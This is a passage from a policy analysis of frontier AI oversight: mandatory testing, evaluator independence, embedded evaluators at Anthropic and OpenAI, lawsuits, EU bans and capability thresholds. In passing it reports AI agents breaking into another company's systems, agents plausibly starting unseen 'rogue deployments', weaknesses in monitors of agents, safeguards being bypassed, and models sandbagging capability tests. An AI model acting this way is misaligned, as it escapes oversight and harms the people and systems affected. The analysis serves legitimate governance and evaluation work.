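Even an honest tester needs access to the model. At present, developers grant access at their discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. Under this arrangement, Britain's AI Security Institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A mandatory system solves the problem only if the law also specifies what access must include. Testers who could query Kestrel only through its public interface, with all the filters on, would have trouble telling whether the model itself was safe or the filters were blocking dangerous outputs.

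Some results will be dangerous to disclose. A full account of how Kestrel breaks into the water utility, for example, would show others how to do it. FINRA has never had to handle such a finding. An AI body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for foreign spies. Too much secrecy would make the body something like an intelligence agency, with little public accountability. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary. A workable compromise would be to publish the verdict and the deadline for a fix but keep the method secret.

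People with the skill to run these tests are scarce, and most work for the companies. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay and bring in outside researchers for temporary posts, although people who expect to return to a developer have a reason not to offend one. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The largest funding proposal for CAISI so far is a House bill that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as reported in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That seems modest, since a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in two days.

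Even skilled testers can miss rare behaviour. Suppose Kestrel attacks the utility an average of once in every 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that 500 attempts reveal nothing is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack at least once. A fair report would therefore include the number of attempts and the failure rate the testers could rule out. The council complains that results usually leave this uncertainty out.

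Kestrel may also change after it passes. A developer can give a model new tools or further training within weeks, whereas an aircraft keeps its certified design. OpenAI proposes thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Hassabis proposes updating the tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and eventually keeping some secret from developers so that nobody could train a model to pass them. These precautions are useful, but nobody has yet settled how well a test result predicts what a model will do in ordinary use, which is a reason for caution about any certificate, including one from a government agency.

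### Three jobs, three budgets

A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three jobs from the start and fund them differently. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Another would build shared testing infrastructure. Evaluators would then use the specifications and infrastructure to examine a model.

For Kestrel, the specification might be that a model fails if it completes an attack on a utility in more than one of every 1,000 attempts. The infrastructure would include the simulated utility and the computers that run it. The evaluator would make the attempts and report the result. If the industry paid for all three, it could relax the limit to one in 100, and even an honest evaluator would then have to pass Kestrel.

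Under the proposal, only neutral, non-industry money would therefore fund the specifications. Industry could pay for the shared infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks. The companies' money would then go to the expensive equipment, where it would give them less influence, but still some. For example, a developer could press for a simulated utility with unusually good defences, which would make Kestrel look harmless. The people who write the specifications should therefore be able to inspect and reject the equipment.

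Separation does less to shield evaluators from financial pressure, though they face the credit-rating problem most directly. The best fit is probably a fixed levy, with a public body assigning the evaluators, as in Gujarat. This would work with any of the four national designs, since an agency, a FINRA-style body and a licensing office could each collect a levy. A government can therefore decide who pays evaluators separately from whether they should be officials.

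### Where the plans stand

In July the Trump administration was considering a regulator much like the one Hassabis proposed. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan for an independent body reporting to the SEC. Companies had complained that the government was intervening case by case, as when export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not seen it, and officials had not decided how to fund the body or what kinds of tests to use.

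The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September created no such regulator. His executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act now seems to be splitting into two versions. Vedomosti reported that its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped in late November that the House would pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress starts on 3 January 2027. His Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, is reworking the act, so far without his agreement, and Lau and colleagues note that her version adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Bills that haven't become law by 3 January lapse, so her version will probably have to be introduced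 in the new Congress. Preemption of state laws has divided supporters before. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft by the same two members the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and it is before two House committees. The bill is closer to Amodei's agency, although the NSA would carry out the reviews. If Kestrel's developer handed over the model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to examine it, or until 30 April with an extension. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but as in OpenAI's blueprint, it could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The NSA has the clearances that a private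 tester lacks, but a secretive agency is poorly suited to persuading the public that a model is safe.

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, joins the House in January and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Any binding design will be hard to pass. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 259 House seats, so even if every Democrat in both chambers votes in favour, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

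## What do civil society and academia contribute?

A binding federal law on frontier AI may be years away, so campaign groups and universities have to influence developers without one. Civil society has done best when it could enlist a legislature or an attorney general, and academia when it produced facts that both sides accepted. Nonprofit research organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models and now has staff working inside Anthropic, fall between civil society and academia.

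### What campaign groups have achieved

Civil society's clearest result is California's SB 53. Economic Security California Action and Encode helped write it after Governor Newsom vetoed their first bill, but they could not keep the independent audit requirement in it.

Scorecards have had less visible effects. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gives AI companies school-style grades, and in July 2025 the best was Anthropic's C+. The institute also sends the companies a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outsiders that had tested its o3 model, and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. That record is useful, but OpenAI wrote the answers itself, and it is hard to find a case where a bad grade made a company change its practices.

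Complaints can do more if the official who receives them has the power to act. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* records that in early 2024 the consumer group twice asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. Other groups, former employees and Elon Musk pressed the same point. In October 2025 Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware let OpenAI restructure, but on conditions that kept the nonprofit in control. OpenAI had originally planned to end that control, so the critics got part of what they wanted, though nobody can say how much was due to Public Citizen.

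ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta later sued OpenAI on California's behalf, in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in July, one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It isn't clear whether any group's complaint prompted the case.

Civil society also helps employees who want to speak out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, advised some of them without charge. SB 53 later protected some employees from retaliation.

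Some of the people most affected by AI have no part in these talks. In November 2025, victims and their families brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm they blamed on ChatGPT, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit that helped bring the cases. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI with similar allegations. The families may not have caused that, but they had put their evidence before a court almost a year earlier.

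### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five developers from building more capable models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division.

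The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that harm the public as well as those that harm rivals. They say the companies have violated the state's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also cite a state law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

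Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a 10 November stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the groups may be able to meet this requirement. The remedy is harder to obtain, because California judges can refuse to issue an order that would have them run complicated economic policy, and somebody would have to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the last.

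An injunction would also leave an uneven playing field. It would bind five companies, each frozen at its own current level, but not Microsoft, Amazon, well-funded start-ups or any Chinese developer. OpenAI has made a similar objection in another case, in which Florida asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman said policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's motion is still pending.

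The nonprofits' suit was only three weeks old at the start of December. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents, even if they never get the injunction they want.

### What academics have achieved

Some of the best evidence that outside testing changes companies' behaviour comes from face analysis, a much simpler technology than frontier AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the results became public and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen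 by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for that group. The comparison suggests that public testing, and not just general progress, explains some of the improvement.

That test needed only a set of photographs and products that any customer could use. Finding out whether a model might act against its own developer requires much more access. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no university had comparable access. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

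Universities can also measure how much companies disclose, as Stanford does with its Foundation Model Transparency Index. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI earned a point for naming the software that collects its training data from the web. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford had changed some of the questions, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

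Legislators need somebody to put this evidence together. The governments at the 2023 British summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report for this purpose and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised them. The writers had the final say over the text, which summarised research on capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending any policy. The team published two shorter updates before the second edition in February 2026 because a yearly report was already too slow.

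The report's influence is easiest to see in its vocabulary. California's academic working group used the report's definition of artificial general intelligence, as a passage quoted in Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* shows. Common definitions make it easier to compare state laws, but they don't make anyone safer by themselves.

Academics also chair negotiations, as they did in California and for the EU's code. People are more likely to trust a chair who has no commercial interests. Transformer reports that Scott Wiener, whose AI bill had been vetoed, called the Californian group's draft "brilliant", and that Dean Ball, a well-known critic of the bill, called it "solid". But professors can have commercial interests. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, the year before.

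### What limits them

Developers decide what outsiders can test, and even a government may not be able to test enough. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and needed six hours of expert work to find a way around all its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly check the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

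Computing power and staff are also scarce outside the companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 uses a different measure but shows a similar pattern, with industry producing nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024.

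A company can close the accounts of researchers who study its products without permission, or threaten to sue them. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk in AI, where terms of service can forbid the tests that would reveal a flaw. It proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith safety research, and several hundred people signed a letter in support.

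Company representatives outnumber those from civil society and academia on standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Their employers pay them to attend meetings for years, which few charities or universities can afford to do.

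Many academics also take industry money. Among computer science professors at four leading North American universities, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of those whose funding it could trace had received some from large technology companies. That doesn't show that the money changed their conclusions. But a professor who hopes for another grant may choose a different subject, and a disclosure form would not reveal that.

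### The charge of ties to Anthropic

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of being "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) bases the accusation on the foundation into which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put his Anthropic shares. He says the foundation pays for much of the AI safety field, including METR and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. He argues that all of them therefore need Anthropic to prosper, and that frightening the public helps it do so.

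Moskovitz has confirmed that the foundation holds the Anthropic shares and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a Forbes estimate that he donated up to 0.8 percent of the company, which was valued at $965 billion in May. That comes to at most about $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion is at the top of the range.

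The link to METR is much weaker. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz's foundation, or Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that works with it. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors METR doesn't name. Some of the money could have come indirectly, but nothing in these disclosures supports the word "payroll". METR does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies, which it needs for its tests and which they could withdraw.

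Bass's argument better fits some other organisations, such as Epoch AI, whose estimates help outsiders work out which models the state laws cover. Epoch's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. According to Protos, Coefficient also supplied most of Tarbell's funding as of 2025, though Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the Anthropic shares did not literally go to his organisation. Even so, groups that rely on a donor close to a large Anthropic shareholder have an indirect interest in the company, whether or not they act on it.

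The theory also holds only if alarm helps Anthropic's share price. It might, if it advertises the models as powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But alarm has also led to a lawsuit that seeks to freeze Anthropic's models.

The personal ties are easier to document than the financial ones. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for financial auditors.

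METR has published criticism of Anthropic. It lists a three-week exercise, reported in March 2026, in which one of its staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the autumn METR questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A fair evaluator might well reach those conclusions, but a friendly one might too, so they don't show which METR is.

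Anthropic's payments to its own evaluator are a much plainer conflict of interest, but they have drawn less attention. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly, and that it admits pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such arrangements.

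### Embedded evaluators as a test case

On 12 September, Amodei promised to give evaluators employee-like access, and Altman matched the promise. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trained them.

Evaluators had been working more closely with the companies for some time. METR once described its work with them as "informal" and said it had no formal right of access. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received non-public evidence, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

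OpenAI let outsiders in for short visits that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a separate three-week pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not disclose what it removed.

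The companies announced their embedded programmes a month apart. The most detailed terms are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
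| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Free with approved employees; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports; anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company can remove | A few categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

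On paper, Anthropic has nearly kept its promise. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes two lower tiers of access, the lowest of which requires evaluators to get Anthropic's permission to publish.

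OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which is less than it proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

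Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noticed that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" without Slack, she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

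Companies have reasons to be careful. Reuters reported that they fear evaluators could pass secrets to rivals, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But OpenAI already shows evaluators source code and unreleased models, so it would be odd to withhold ordinary staff conversations once legal and personal matters were filtered out.

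Even employee-like access may achieve little with a team this small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Amodei and Anthropic have both used the comparison to banking, but Gyges sees a deeper problem with it, which is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

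### What would make an outsider independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Both conditions are sensible, but Anthropic would struggle to show that Accenture meets the second.

The most important thing evaluators lack is probably a right of access. An evaluator that can lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the next one, even if it takes no money from the company. A law could give accredited evaluators access for a fixed term, such as two years, and let the company end it early only with a regulator's consent. Until there is such a law, a contract could give some protection by requiring the company to announce any early end publicly and explain why.

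The levy that would suit other testers could also pay for embedded evaluators. It would follow a rule stated by a speaker quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026): "auditees can pay but not select". Evaluators should also have no other significant business with the company, disclose close personal relationships, and not assign staff to review a recent employer. A complete ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know how these systems work.

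Evaluators should be able to publish without permission and mark every redaction, as METR can at Anthropic. They also need AI company employees to feel safe talking to them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, supposedly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the researchers' former colleagues a reason to say less. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to officials or to managers in their own company, but not if they report them to a private evaluator.

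These conditions would have to apply to every frontier developer. At present, a company that gives evaluators more access is likely to have more of its failures published, while a rival that gives them none appears to have fewer. Outsiders have reported weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring. Google, Meta and xAI promised independent audits in the White House accord, but they have not matched Anthropic's offer of employee-like access.

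## Which practices could be prohibited, and how would a ban be enforced?

Evaluators inside a company can report a breach only if a rule exists. Prohibitions for frontier AI could cover how people use it, how companies develop it, and how those companies treat their competitors and staff. In judging any prohibition, it helps to ask whether lawmakers can define the conduct, whether anyone can observe a breach, whether a court or agency can punish it in time, and whether the prohibition falls equally on all competitors.

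### Banned uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality;
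- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for kidnapping victims.

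On 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine under Article 5 is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on inferring emotions at work does fairly well on the four questions. A call centre, for example, cannot legally use software that listens to its employees' voices and flags those who sound angry. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it could still look for anger in a written transcript, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The definition is therefore usable but leaves an obvious loophole. Employees may not notice the software, but the seller has to advertise it, which gives regulators a way to find it. An authority can order the employer to switch it off before most of the harm is done. The ban also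 applies to every seller and employer in the EU, whatever its size or nationality.

The new ban on intimate images is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people in photographs. It is harder to apply to a general image model that does this only when a user words the request cleverly, because the dispute will be about how much the developer did to prevent it.

Article 5 does little about the race between frontier developers. A company could obey all of it while training a model that nobody could control.

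### Calls to ban superintelligence

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The signatories left the choice of limits to governments but suggested some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy themselves without permission. As of early December 2026, no such agreement appeared close.

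A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among the signatories. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill, quotes their demand for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The ban would be conditional, but its conditions would be very hard to meet.

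Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

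The change matters because a model that only matches competent lawyers, programmers and translators might fall under the first version but not the second. The sponsors don't explain in either summary whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve.

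Those penalties are severe, but they would come too late if a system had already escaped human control. Officials might also hesitate to dissolve a large company over a borderline case. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on the pause and the monitoring. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that the department finds the system early enough and can still shut it down.

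The sponsors' best political argument is that AI companies themselves promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" in that case, along with a pause pledge that Anthropic later dropped. Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass in the outgoing Congress and will otherwise lapse in January.

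### Capability thresholds

Lawmakers could instead set a series of thresholds and require more safeguards at each. Thresholds based on training compute are the easiest to write into law. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. This would let Congress update the law as the technology changes instead of starting again, but each update would have to wait for a vote.

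In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as well as requiring proof of safeguards at each threshold. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they argue that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it went far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

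For the measurement, they suggest using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A better model would assign higher probabilities and get a lower score.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. If perplexity became a legal threshold, a company trying to stay within the limit would want a bad score and could train its model to do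 worse on the official text. To prevent this, an outside tester would need to choose the text and keep it secret.

According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. A law might forbid training beyond a certain capability until monitors could catch 95 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage (the numbers are invented). A detection rate is easier to test than whether a model is "safe", but a model might hide real sabotage better than the planted kind.

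Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Diario TI notes that they rely on standards agreed between companies and give governments no particular role. Such an agreement could break antitrust law. But Pachocki suggested in September that company safety frameworks might have to become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

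Amodei wants thresholds in law. Developers could not train or deploy models past them without matching gains in safety and security.

### The waiting period in detail

Amodei's other limit, the waiting period, is the most precise of these proposals, so it best shows how much work it takes to define a ban. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

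A waiting period limits how often a company can use one generation of AI to build the next, but not how large each improvement can be. If each generation needed the previous one's help and all other work took no time, a legal wait of 90 days would allow about four generations a year, and a legal wait of 60 days would allow about six. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. If a new generation came every six months, the legal wait would remove the new model's help for a third to a half of that time.

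| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days | 14 days, perhaps more later |
| Trigger | A much more capable model | Any newly trained model that advances the frontier |
| Who can change it | Congress | Anthropic |

Anthropic's rule seems to apply to more models, because a small advance would trigger it. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

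A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model would have to define what counts as new. Suppose a regulator scores models on an index, and a gain of 10 points triggers the wait. A developer could make five upgrades of 3 points each and use each one immediately, gaining 15 points without waiting. The regulator could prevent this by measuring each gain from the last model that completed a wait. The rule would also have to cover partly trained models, because a developer could use one to help design the next model before training officially ended.

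**What counts as helping to build the next model?** Nobody could sensibly ban all AI assistance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. During the wait, they could still use the previous model. The ban would clearly cover using the new model to design training methods or write training data. Other cases are less clear. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it counts if a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or runs experiments and picks the best results. Both probably should count, since either could make the next model more capable. A simpler rule would keep the new model off the systems used by teams working on capabilities. This would block some harmless work, but an inspector could check compliance without judging the purpose of every request.

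**What is safety work?** Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its six-week delay, so this work can begin as soon as a model is approved for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The exemption makes sense because the delay is supposed to give people time to study and secure the model. But safety research can also make AI more capable. The safety researcher Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and helped make ChatGPT possible. A law could let safety teams use the new model immediately but keep their results out of capability training until the delay ended.

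Embedded evaluators could detect a breach by checking the developer's records of which teams had used the new model, but rivals and the public would not have access to those records. If the developer sold the model during the wait, another company might use it to improve its own models, so the law would have to bind every frontier developer that used the model, not only the one that trained it.

Penalties would need to be quick and large. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion breaks the rule and gains a two-month lead that raises its revenue by 10 percent during those months. It earns about $333 million extra. If inspectors catch half of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $667 million to outweigh that gain on average. The company would also keep whatever it had learned from the new model, so a better penalty might be to delay that model's successor for longer than the time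 gained.

Whether the rule would fall equally on competitors depends on how it measures "much more capable". If it compares a new model with the best in the industry, the leader has to wait but a company catching up does not. If it compares the model with the developer's own last one, a company behind the leader also has to wait, even though its new model adds nothing to the frontier. The first version reduces the leader's advantage, but it fits the rule's purpose better because the unfamiliar risks come from models that exceed all earlier ones.

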